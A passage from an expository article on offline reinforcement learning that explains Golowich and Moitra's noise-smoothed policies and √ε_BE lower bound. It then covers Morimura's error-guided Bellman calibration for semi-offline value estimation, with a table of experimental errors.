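for a small number t. Both values of f are within order ε_BE of linear in the current features, so the quotient is within order ε_BE/t of linear. If ε_BE is zero, t can shrink to zero, and the update for a greedy policy is exactly linear. Otherwise, a small t enlarges the error, and with a large t the quotient no longer describes the greedy policy.

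Golowich and Moitra therefore make the policies smoother. Before each choice, the agent adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to the weights and takes the best action under the perturbed weights. Leaving out factors of d and H, the update for such a policy is within ε_BE/τ of linear, and the noise lowers the value by about τ. The sum τ + ε_BE/τ is smallest when τ = √ε_BE. For ε_BE = 0.0001, the sum is 0.02 at τ = 0.01 and 0.101 when τ is ten times larger or smaller.

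No algorithm can avoid the square root on every problem. For every ε_BE between 0 and 1 and every sample size, there are problems with two features, two steps and four actions in which any algorithm loses at least a constant times √ε_BE relative to a well-covered policy. In these problems, the data's features at the last step all point in one direction, so the learner cannot find out whether the weight on the other feature is 1 or −1. An online agent could find out by trying an action with the missing feature and observing its reward.

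The comparison policy in these problems is not the optimal one. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be proportional to ε_BE when the data cover the optimal policy, the case practitioners care about most.

### A little data from the evaluated policy

A small amount of new data can remove some of these limits. In the example with the unknown reward r, a single visit to the second state would reveal r. Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, considers a learner with a large off-policy dataset, a pretrained value predictor, and a small sample collected with the policy being evaluated. A company might have such a sample after a short trial of a new recommendation system.

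The method extends Bellman calibration, which van der Laan and Kallus proposed in 2025. Their procedure groups states with similar predictions, replaces each group's prediction with its average Bellman target, and repeats. It requires neither completeness nor realizability, but it cannot separate states that share a prediction. In the one-off process, LSTD predicts 9 for both states, so they form one group. The group's average target is 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9, so calibration doesn't change the predictions.

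Morimura uses the small on-policy sample to train a model of the predictor's temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted next prediction minus the current prediction. The method then groups states by this modelled error instead, and adds a correction to each group computed from the large dataset. In the one-off process, the error is 0.1 in the first state and −0.9 in the second. A model with inputs beyond the constant feature therefore separates the two states, and repeated corrections bring their values to 1 and 0.

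The modelled error is used only to sort states into groups, so its size can be wrong as long as the states in each group have similar true errors. Morimura proves that the part of the original error that varies within groups enters the final bound multiplied by 1/(1−γ) and a coverage constant. The bound also contains a term of order ε_BE/(1−γ)³, where ε_BE is the inherent Bellman error of the class of functions of the modelled error. At γ = 0.99, this term is on the order of a million times ε_BE. It arises because a temporal-difference error describes one step, while the predictor's error at a state depends on all the steps that follow, and two states with the same one-step error can have different futures. Training the error model on complete observed returns avoids the term, but long returns are often unavailable.

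The table gives root-mean-square errors averaged over ten runs. The errors for the customer simulator are multiplied by 1−γ. "Direct" means adding the modelled error to the prediction.

| Problem and predictor | Original predictor | Grouped by prediction | Direct | Grouped by modelled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer simulator, linear (18 fitting rounds) | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.325 | 0.298 |
| Customer simulator, neural network | 0.833 | 0.718 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
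| Synthetic problem, linear | 0.429 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.364 |
| HalfCheetah | 25.66 | 29.48 | 23.43 | 22.98 |

Grouping by the modelled error improved on the original predictor in every case, although on HalfCheetah its advantage over the direct correction was within about one standard error. The synthetic problem is the closest to linear misspecification. Its state has ten coordinates, only two of which matter, and a linear function cannot represent the true values. With 100 on-policy and 5,000 off-policy transitions, the method reduced the error by 15 per cent.

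In the customer simulator and the synthetic problem, the original predictor was trained without importance weights, so it estimated the value of the policy that collected the data. Part of each gain comes from making up for evaluating the wrong policy, an error that would remain even with perfect features. The gains therefore don't cleanly measure how much misspecification the method can repair.
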